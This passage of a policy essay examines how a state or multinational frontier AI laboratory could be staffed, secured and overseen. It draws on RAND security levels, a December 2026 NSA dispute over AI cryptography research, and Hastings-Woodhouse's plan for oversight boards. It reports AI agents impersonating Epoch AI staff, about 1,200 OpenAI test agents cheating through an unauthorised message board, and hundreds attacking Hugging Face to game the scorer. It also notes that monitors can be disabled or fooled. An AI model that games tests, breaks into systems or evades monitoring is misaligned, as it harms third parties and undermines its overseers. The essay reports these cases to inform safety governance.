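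The losses could be worst within particular teams. A company can replace 30% of its staff in time, but a team may be stuck for weeks if the only person who understands why a training run keeps failing is excluded for being Chinese or French. Anthropic experienced some of this disruption in June 2026, when the Fable 5 directive barred its foreign employees from using its best models. A laboratory under permanent rules of this kind would have to plan around them from the start.

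Britain has been more flexible. In its job advertisements, the AI Security Institute has encouraged people of any nationality to apply, while warning that some posts need a higher clearance, for which officials normally expect several years' residence in Britain. The institute can recruit this widely because much of its work is not secret.

A multinational laboratory could recruit from a bigger pool of researchers, but might have to decide which countries' security clearances to accept. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a laboratory open to EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Programme directors would pay universities and companies to do the open research, and the laboratory's own teams would do the sensitive work. This would keep most jobs open to foreigners, but it would work less well as the models improved, because more of the research would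 become sensitive and have to move to the laboratory's own teams.

Nationality rules could also help such a laboratory. If the US government made it hard for foreigners to work on frontier models there, some of them would go home, and a European or Canadian laboratory would be an obvious place to apply. Abecassis and colleagues counted 87 leading researchers with roots or jobs outside the two superpowers, which gives some idea of how many might have options elsewhere.

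### Everyone in one place

Recruiting the best people into one laboratory would let them pool their knowledge. Much of what a good AI engineer knows is not in any paper, such as which warning signs in a training run are harmless and which promising ideas have already failed on a large scale. Companies keep these failures secret from one another, so each pays to repeat the others' mistakes. This is expensive because experiments can take up much of a company's computing. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than on the final training of its models. A merged laboratory could run each experiment once and share the result with everyone.

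A state laboratory would also have enough people for jobs that small groups neglect, such as writing software that restarts a training run quickly when a chip fails. The teams behind several of Europe's public models have had to do this work with a few engineers in different cities.

Some of the repetition is useful, however. If two companies try the same idea and get different results, one of them may find a mistake. With a single laboratory, a badly run experiment could lead researchers to abandon a good idea for years, because nobody else would have the chips to try it again. ICOT's devotion to logic programming shows how long one institute can pursue a single approach. The leaders of a merged laboratory could set up rival teams, but the teams would still share a director and a budget.

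A state laboratory that hired professors would take teachers away from universities. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, two finance researchers, found that after AI professors left North American universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was strongest when the professors had tenure or worked on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. Losing the same kind of professor to a state laboratory would presumably have a similar effect, and the government would be funding the damage to its own universities.

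The laboratory could avoid this more easily than a company could. It could let professors keep their university posts, as Summerfield has at Oxford, and teach for part of the week. It could also copy CERN, where most physicists are visitors with jobs at home, although the people in charge of a months-long training run could not come and go as freely.

The loss of independent critics is harder to repair. Judging whether a frontier model is safe takes much the same skills as building one, and few people have them. If a government hired most of these people, its ministers would have few well-qualified outsiders to ask whether the laboratory was telling them the truth. Researchers who stayed outside might also be reluctant to criticize the laboratory, since it would control the best jobs and the only large public supply of computing power. In a small country, one laboratory could employ most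 of the experts. The United States has enough experts for several laboratories, though fewer with recent experience of training the largest models.

The Centre for Future Generations describes two models of public research that deal with this trade-off in opposite ways. DARPA funds researchers where they already work instead of hiring them, which supports more approaches at once. A "focused research organisation" hires a full-time team to solve one problem, which is better suited to building something large. Training a frontier model clearly calls for a focused research organisation. Many of the safety questions about that model would suit DARPA's approach, as long as the outside researchers could get access to it.

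### If AI does the research

AI systems may soon do much of the researchers' work. A laboratory short of researchers could then run more copies of a model, and would need chips more than recruits. The industry already spends more on computing than on staff. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $6.8 billion went on computing and less than a third on everything else, including salaries.

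The same number of chips can also do more of this work each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chips better suited to running agents explain the difference, so a laboratory that bought its chips late would get more research out of each one than a laboratory that bought early.

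AI agents cannot yet fully replace staff. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had given six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can fail that demanding test and still save a good researcher a great deal of time. Agents also need supervision. In October, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, although they got no private data. A laboratory that relied on thousands of such agents would need people who could notice such behaviour, and they might be harder to find than programmers.

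A state laboratory would also be at a disadvantage because its competitors own the best AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their systems to develop competing models, and either company could keep its strongest research model for itself. The laboratory could use open-weight models instead, but it would then start with weaker agents than its rivals. The US government could demand better access for its own laboratory, while European governments would have to negotiate for it and could offer little in return except customers.

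If research comes to depend mostly on chips, different countries will have the best chance of success. Britain, Canada and France have many good researchers but little computing power, and Abecassis and colleagues count on such countries to contribute talent, among other things. The Gulf states, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as courting developers with energy and capital, have the opposite strengths. A European government that believed AI would soon do most AI research would have reason to spend first on power stations and data centres, and to hire a small group of excellent people to direct the machines. If it were wrong, it would still own a large computing centre that its universities and companies could use, which would be much better than employing 3,000 researchers without the computers to run their experiments.

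## What would secrecy protect, and what would it cost?

A state laboratory would have to decide which of four things to keep secret: its model weights, its training methods, its test results, and the fact that a model can do a particular thing.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a model's weights. Anyone who obtained them could run the model and retrain it to ignore its safeguards, so a leak would benefit both foreign governments and criminals. Keeping the weights secret does fairly little harm, because scientists and companies can still use the model through the laboratory's servers.

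A rival that steals a training method saves time and chips but still has to train a model. Secrecy hurts other researchers, who repeat experiments that have already failed. If the method makes models safer, secrecy also hurts everyone who uses a model built without it.

Most test results are more useful to honest people than to attackers. A hospital needs to know how often a model invents facts, and another developer needs to know about a fault that its own model may share. A detailed record of how a model helped someone make a nerve agent is an exception.

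The laboratory may also want to hide the fact that a model has a particular capability. A leak would show rivals what is worth trying, even if it didn't show them how to do it. But secrecy also harms people who could have protected themselves if they had known. The National Security Agency (NSA), for example, once kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it used for spying. Somebody obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Earlier notice would have given them more time to do so.

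### Five levels of security

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
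| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Some defences are simple in principle, such as limiting how fast data can leave the building. A model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the only line out carries 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about two and a half years to send out a copy. The same line could carry some 1,700 words a second, which is plenty for a few hundred researchers but not enough for millions of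 customers. A laboratory that only did research could therefore protect its weights much more easily than one that also sold a chatbot.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is written mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more used internally than sold. It covers what goes into a model and what comes out, as well as the weights. An attacker who could alter what goes in might plant a hidden fault, and one who could collect enough of the output might train an imitation.

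Companies have set themselves lower targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's reasons for choosing only level 2 for a model that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The company thinks the attackers who would benefit most are unlikely to have the skill to steal the model. It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it, because a company that adopted it alone would slow its own research while its competitors carried on.

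Nevo and colleagues doubted that companies could reach the top security level by themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) summarises their finding that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. That supports government help more than government ownership. Officials could vet a company's staff, warn it about particular hackers and test its systems by attacking them, without owning it. Ownership would mainly add the power to accept slower research in return for better security, a trade that a company with impatient investors might refuse.

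Training methods are much harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal methods and proposes another five levels of protection. Engineers can lock up weights because they are files, but a method is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and a researcher can give some methods away in a short conversation. Protecting methods well would mean controlling who talks to whom, as General Groves did during the war, and that would slow the research. A sensible laboratory might put most of its effort into protecting the weights and assume that its methods will leak within a year or two.

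### What insiders told Gladstone AI

Harris and Harris (2025) give the most alarming account of security at American AI companies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they conclude that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. They interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers at these companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers, and visited data centres with some of the former soldiers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier reported on AI risks for the State Department.

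Harris and Harris's earlier sources had told them that foreign states regularly stole the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies probably saw everything it did. Harris and Harris also warn that American data centres depend on Chinese parts, some of which could hide surveillance equipment. A government project that bought the same parts would have the same weakness, and replacing the suppliers would take years.

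It is hard to know how much of this to believe. The quotations are anonymous. Harris and Harris also blacked out parts of the text and randomised the length of the gaps, so readers can't tell how much is missing. People who agree to talk to a security consultancy are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they may suspect a theft without having seen any evidence of one. The report includes a dissenting comment from a former OpenAI researcher, but he disputes only the company's motives. He thinks its leaders knew they had probably been penetrated and did not care.

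By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that lost its weights would have good reason to hide the theft, or might never notice it. The proven cases that Harris and Harris cite involve things other than weights, such as the trade secrets a former Google engineer took and the Microsoft security key Chinese hackers obtained. Their interviews are good evidence that many insiders thought security was poor in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that China had the weights.

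Harris and Harris also make an argument that doesn't depend on secret sources. They say companies discouraged their researchers from talking to officials, so Chinese intelligence might have known more about OpenAI's progress than the American government did. A state laboratory would solve that problem for its own models. The government has since begun testing companies' models before release, which is a cheaper way to learn about them.

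### Could the law make AI research secret?

A government could keep most of its own laboratory's work secret without a new law. Ordinary American classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work that a contractor does for it. It doesn't cover research that a company pays for and carries out for itself.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except what the Atomic Energy Commission had decided was safe to publish. A later act kept much the same rule. The rule applies even if no official has marked a document as secret. If a student works out a bomb design at home, the design is secret from the moment it exists, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

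Under the present definition of restricted data, an AI model could produce such data by designing a warhead, but a method for training the model would not count. Congress could write a new definition for AI, though it would struggle to decide what to restrict. A better training method is as useful to a drug company as to an army, and thousands of people at universities and companies might discover it. Courts might also object. In 1979 a judge blocked the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court has decided whether the government can enforce the restricted data rule against someone who never had access to government secrets. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

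The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies more directly to private inventors. If a defence agency thinks disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly, and around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for an encryption device, but officials withdrew the order after his university protested.

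These orders would rarely stop an AI company, because they apply only when someone seeks a patent. A company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead, and nobody can patent a mathematical theorem. Export law is more powerful, as the Fable 5 directive showed, but it controls who may receive a technology rather than what a company may study.

### The codebreaking dispute of December 2026

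In late 2026 the government appears to have obtained a great deal of secrecy without formally using any of these laws. The dispute concerns encryption, much of which relies on calculations that are very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two huge prime numbers, but recovering the primes from the result normally takes far too long. A large quantum computer could break this kind of encryption, so engineers had already begun to replace it with "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics.

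Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to their findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish replacing their encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

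The same work had been much more open a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack endangered a system in use, so publishing them was an easy decision.

Officials were more worried about what came next. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the government asked the companies to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Anthropic put this research on hold in October and Google practically stopped its own in November.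 The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, give the agency the first look at important results, and limit what paying customers could do.

It is still unclear what the NSA asked for. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputes the accounts of a pause. The joint statement announces no pause and argues against slowing legitimate research. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what legal authority the NSA would have for such restrictions.

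The argument for secrecy here is fairly good. Foreign governments already store encrypted messages that they can't yet read, and most banks and hospitals will take longer than Anthropic to change their systems. If the method leaked before they had done so, a great many people would be exposed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work, because its interest in encryption is unusually strong.

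The best-known reply is Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes between taking care over what to publish and slowing discovery. She supports giving engineers time to repair a system before anyone describes how to break it. But she doesn't think governments can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few companies, so a pause would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an enemy might find anyway. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on those products.

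The companies' experience supports her, because two of them found weaknesses separately within a few months. China might still not find them, since Anthropic and OpenAI have better models than anyone there, but that lead may be short. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problem, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Castro (2026) likewise argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that restrictions could leave Americans more exposed.

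Goldwasser's argument is especially strong for encryption because a replacement already exists and people only have to install it. It would be weaker for a model that could design a new virus, since no one could deliver a fix to every person. The history of encryption also shows the limits of openness, because outsiders had studied these systems for decades without publicly reporting the weaknesses that AI found.

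The NSA's spying role is another reason to be careful about giving it the first look. The agency protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, and it can use the weaknesses it keeps secret for spying. Someone outside the agency would need to decide when to warn the public, or the Windows mistake could happen again on a larger scale.

The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that publishing papers on encryption might break arms export laws, though the agency said he had acted on his own. *Thomas Massie Fought the NSA* (Rachelandthecity, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, recounts that Congress refused to limit what researchers could publish, and that the agency then invited professors to submit papers for review before publication. Professors could ignore that invitation fairly safely, but an AI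 company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release might find a request harder to refuse.

### What outsiders could not check

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains why this matters more for some results than others. Anyone could check the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version and seeing whether it recovered the secret key. The AES result was a subtle improvement in speed, which a short test could not confirm. Even when a computer has checked a formal proof, a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem says what its author thinks it says. A closed laboratory could easily verify a result like the HAWK attack by itself, but it might not employ the one person who would notice a mistake in a subtler result.

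Secrecy would make a laboratory's safety research harder to check. If a laboratory tests a model for dangerous behaviour and finds none, the model may be safe, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. Outside researchers who could see the test could try other questions, and might find that the same test had missed a problem in another model.

A safety finding is also much less valuable if only one laboratory has it. If a state laboratory discovered that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, every other developer using the method, foreign or domestic, would want to know. Even nuclear weapons officials have sometimes shared safety measures with an enemy. In 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, publicly described American safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar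 ones. An AI laboratory might gain even more from sharing, because a rival's uncontrolled model could do damage in every country.

Voters and legislators would have to take a secret laboratory's claims on trust. VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. The officials may well have made good decisions, but voters cannot tell good decisions from favouritism or excessive caution without knowing which models were blocked and why.

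The December announcements put ordinary organisations in a similar position. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who told people not to ignore the warning but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." British officials confirmed the discovery but stressed there was no immediate threat. A hospital manager choosing between new encryption and new scanners could not judge how urgent the problem was.

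Foreign governments would have the same difficulty, and might be less trusting. Satellites can see a very large data centre, so a rival would know roughly how much computing power the laboratory had but not whether it was designing medicines or weapons. A cautious defence ministry would plan for weapons, and with good reason, since Harris and Harris want an American project to work from the start with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad.

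### Keeping less secret

Few of these drawbacks come from keeping the weights secret, so a laboratory could do that and still publish most of its safety results. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company disclosed that Astra had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity, planned a broad release, and at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The disclosure meant other companies could prepare for attacks by similar models without having access to Astra's full abilities.

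Outside reviewers could examine work that the laboratory could not publish. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests giving AI researchers in sensitive jobs either security clearances or a shorter check, for example for links to foreign intelligence services. A government could use the shorter check for reviewers too. That would let it invite foreign experts whom ordinary American clearance rules exclude, although they probably still would not see the most sensitive work. The laboratory should not choose its own reviewers, because it would be tempted to pick friendly ones.

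Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal channel that must resolve staff safety complaints, not just record them, with a representative to speak for employees who want to stay anonymous. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system could warn a president about a dangerous model, but it would not inform the public.

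A deadline would help with that. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A state laboratory could set a publication date for every withheld safety result and require a written reason from an outside official for any delay. This would work well for flaws that engineers can fix. If an experiment showed how to make a new pathogen, the laboratory might have to publish only its conclusion and the safeguards it had added, and keep the details secret indefinitely.

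## Who would decide what the laboratory builds and who may use it?

An outside reviewer can restrain a state laboratory only if the government that owns the laboratory doesn't also control the reviewer. This separation is easier to arrange with a company. A regulator can fine OpenAI, whereas a fine on a state laboratory would just move public money between government accounts. The minister who promised voters a national AI model might also be responsible for declaring it safe.

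### Governments that inspected themselves

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had two conflicting duties: to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to regulate their safety. In 1972 it held hearings on emergency cooling, the system that should stop a reactor from melting if it loses its normal supply of water. Several scientists from the commission's own laboratories doubted that the system would work. The commission had meanwhile moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to a new type of reactor it wanted to promote. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lost his job in 1973 and later wrote that his concern about reactor safety was part of the reason.

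Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected civilian reactors, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

The reform did not cover the government's own weapons plants, whose owner continued to inspect them. One of these, Rocky Flats near Denver, made the plutonium cores of warheads and had serious fires in 1957 and 1969. The FBI raided it in 1989, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A state AI laboratory would be more like Rocky Flats than like a private power station, because the government would own it and want its product.

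A year before the raid, Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at these plants. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The law requires members to be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must let members into its facilities and respond to the board's recommendations, but it doesn't have to follow them.

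Advice can still influence a department, because a department that publicly rejects an expert warning will have to explain itself if something goes wrong. But the advisers need access and time. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting what its staff could share with the board, and Congress later had to strengthen the board's rights in law. The board can repeat a warning about a nuclear building until someone acts on it, because the building stands for decades. An AI training run may last only two or three months, so a laboratory could finish one before the dispute was settled.

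Research on dangerous viruses is in one way a closer comparison, because the experiment itself can create the danger. Some virologists make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which changes to watch for in nature. Since 2017 the US health department has had a procedure for reviewing the riskiest of these projects before funding them, though only a handful have gone through it.

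In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy. Under it, a scientist would first check whether a proposed experiment fell into one of the listed categories. The university would then review the experiment and plan how to reduce the risk, and the funding agency would decide whether to fund it. The most dangerous work would also need a review at a higher level of government. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written new rules. Officials missed the 120-day deadline he set for writing them.

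The order shows how quickly a government can stop research that it pays for, and it would pay for all the research in a state laboratory. But the suspension came before the detailed rules, so scientists and officials had to work out which projects it covered. The 2024 policy had a different weakness, since it relied on scientists to predict what an experiment would produce. This would be harder for AI developers, who have often been surprised by what a bigger model can do, than for a virologist who changes one gene and has at least a rough idea of the result. A single review before the work begins would therefore not be enough.

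### Seven safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse has a much fuller plan for overseeing an American project that builds AGI, though she takes no position on whether the government should start one. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report how many people she interviewed, who they were or what she asked, so it is safer to read the seven features in her plan as informed suggestions than as the field's consensus.

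| Feature | What it involves | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, emergency messages and protected dissent | Leaders hearing about a danger too late |
| Pause protocols | Danger thresholds set in advance, and staff who can stop a training run | A team carrying on because nobody has the authority to stop |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts whose approval the law requires | The project's leaders approving their own plans |
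| Audit and risk monitoring | One team tests whether the safety measures work, and another estimates the remaining risk | Measures that only look effective, and estimates that suit the managers |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rival projects, and plans for crises | A race against a rival who is not there, and improvised decisions in an emergency |
| Verification project | Technology for checking whether countries obey an AI treaty | Rivals who both want to stop but can't trust each other to do so |
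| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI researchers may do and how fast | Research that outruns the people supervising it |

The Board would be much stronger than the nuclear weapons watchdog. An act of Congress would give it the power to forbid a larger training run or a new use of a model inside the project. The NRC's five commissioners are a better precedent, since they can make binding rules for reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the Board to questions of technical safety to keep it from becoming too powerful. The president and other officials would decide how to use the models in dealings with other countries.

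The right members would be hard to find. Nuclear safety is an established profession, but AI experts disagree about what the main dangers are. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of 111 AI experts had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would look for members in the government's own AI testing centre and in independent research groups. But people who have studied these risks for years usually have strong opinions about them, and a president who wanted fast progress could look for less worried experts.

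A president might also remove members, and their legal power to refuse is much weaker if they can be fired for using it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

The plan repeatedly separates the people who want a decision from those who supply the facts for it. The team that estimates the risk of a training run would have no say in whether to go ahead, so it would have less reason to bias its estimates. The people who track China's progress would not work on the American models, because a frightening estimate of that progress would help the project's budget. A similar separation might have helped the Manhattan Project, which continued after Germany had given up on a bomb.

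Hastings-Woodhouse would cap how much AI agents can speed up research, because if they made it 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. A cap that was easy to defend while the laboratory was well ahead would become much harder to defend once a rival had dropped its own.

### Why approval has to continue during training

Many safety rules concern the release of a model, but a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message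 board to help one another cheat on the test between 7 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, and used it to obtain data.

The investigators read the agents' reasoning to find out why they had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Many agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate, but they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used internally, and roughly 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

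OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. A review held only before a model's release would have covered neither the early signs nor the attack.

According to METR's opening statement, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people conducted the inquiry at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and did not pay them. Under their agreement with the company, they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, or how good the company's own investigation was.

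METR (2026) had already reported similar behaviour. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but people or agents could disable or fool some of these systems.

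The Decoder reported that after the July attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. A government could require this of its own laboratory. Congress did something similar for transport in 1974, when it made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, independent of the Department of Transportation. An investigator with similar independence would not have to negotiate with the laboratory over which questions to ask.

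### One training run, from proposal to appeal

Suppose that a state laboratory wants to train a model with eight times the "effective compute" of its last one. This measure combines the amount of computing with improvements in method, so a run that uses the same chips twice as efficiently counts as twice as large. If the laboratory had a Board of five, Hastings-Woodhouse's rules might work like this:

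1. The training team proposes the run and submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough. The risk monitoring team separately estimates the chance of each serious accident. At least four of the five Board members have to agree before training can start.
2. During training, testers examine the model each time its effective compute doubles, which in this case means three times. A rule that required tests only at every sixfold increase would produce just one.
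3. Once the main training is finished, the team needs another vote before it adds the later stages that make the model useful, such as practice at particular tasks.
4. The team needs another vote before anyone in the laboratory uses the model for real work. The Board might allow it to look for bugs but not to design its successor.
5. The Board votes again whenever the team wants to give the model more access, for example to the internet or to more chips.

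Suppose that in the sixth week an engineer notices copies of the model exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. She can call the officer on duty without first persuading her manager. The officer is a senior colleague who has no contact with the model while on duty, so the model cannot talk him out of acting. He stops the run. Within an hour, she sends a written explanation to the auditors and the risk monitoring team. If they take it seriously, the Board and a senior White House official hear about it a few hours later. The president can also order a stop through the same officer.

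Toyota lets anyone on its assembly lines pull a cord to stop production, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants the laboratory to give its staff a similar power. A spy or an opponent of the project could use it to keep stopping work, so she would require more senior approval the longer a pause lasts. A weaker alternative would let staff request a pause and have the auditors decide quickly, which would protect better against sabotage but be slower in a real emergency.

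If the Board let the run resume and the engineer still thought it was dangerous, she could take her case to a panel of three experts from outside her chain of command. This copies a procedure at the NRC, where staff can also appeal the panel's conclusion. Hastings-Woodhouse does not settle who would hear that final appeal in an AI project. An inspector general who reports to Congress would be a better choice than the Board, which should not judge a complaint about its own decision.

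The training team might also feel wronged. Board members would be blamed for an accident but not for a medicine that went undiscovered because they blocked a model, so they might refuse too often. The team could return with better evidence, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She accepts that her rules would probably halt the project for some time. A government that founded the laboratory to win a race would find that hard to accept and would be tempted to lower the standard of proof.

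The Board would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and small risks add up. If it approved 60 steps over five years, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 6 per cent. The NRC's standard for a reactor is less than one large meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of experience with pumps and valves, but the Board's one-in-a-thousand estimate would be closer to a guess.

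### Votes in a joint laboratory

A laboratory with several owners would also need a way to settle disagreements among them. The Centre for Future Generations proposes three boards for its European laboratory. A board of political representatives, one from each country, would appoint the director, set the terms for new members and approve major decisions to enlarge research programmes or release models. A Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts would advise on enlarging programmes and releasing models. Companies could advise but not vote.

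The Centre would put politicians on the top board because it expects governments to interfere anyway and would rather they did so openly. The weight of each country's vote would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a supermajority of the weighted votes. This favours large contributors more than CERN's system, which gives each member one vote.

Because its rules could become outdated, the plan would also have the laboratory agree in advance to add controls, such as security clearances or another oversight body, if a model has certain abilities. Agreeing on such rules is much easier before anyone knows which project they will delay.

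But the boards would not be very independent of one another. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules and then audit how well the laboratory followed them. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to the politicians' approval. No outside body would formally oversee the politicians' board. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking vote on that board while also enforcing the EU's law on general-purpose models, which would give it a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

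The United States would be unlikely to join a laboratory that its allies could outvote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) therefore uses as its model Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might manage the arrival of very advanced AI, favours Intelsat because satellites, like AI, had both commercial and strategic value.

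Votes in Intelsat depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which the Americans could get only with some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

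Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965, only eight months after the agreement. The allies had accepted American dominance partly because the agreement was temporary. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and management later passed from an American company to Intelsat itself.

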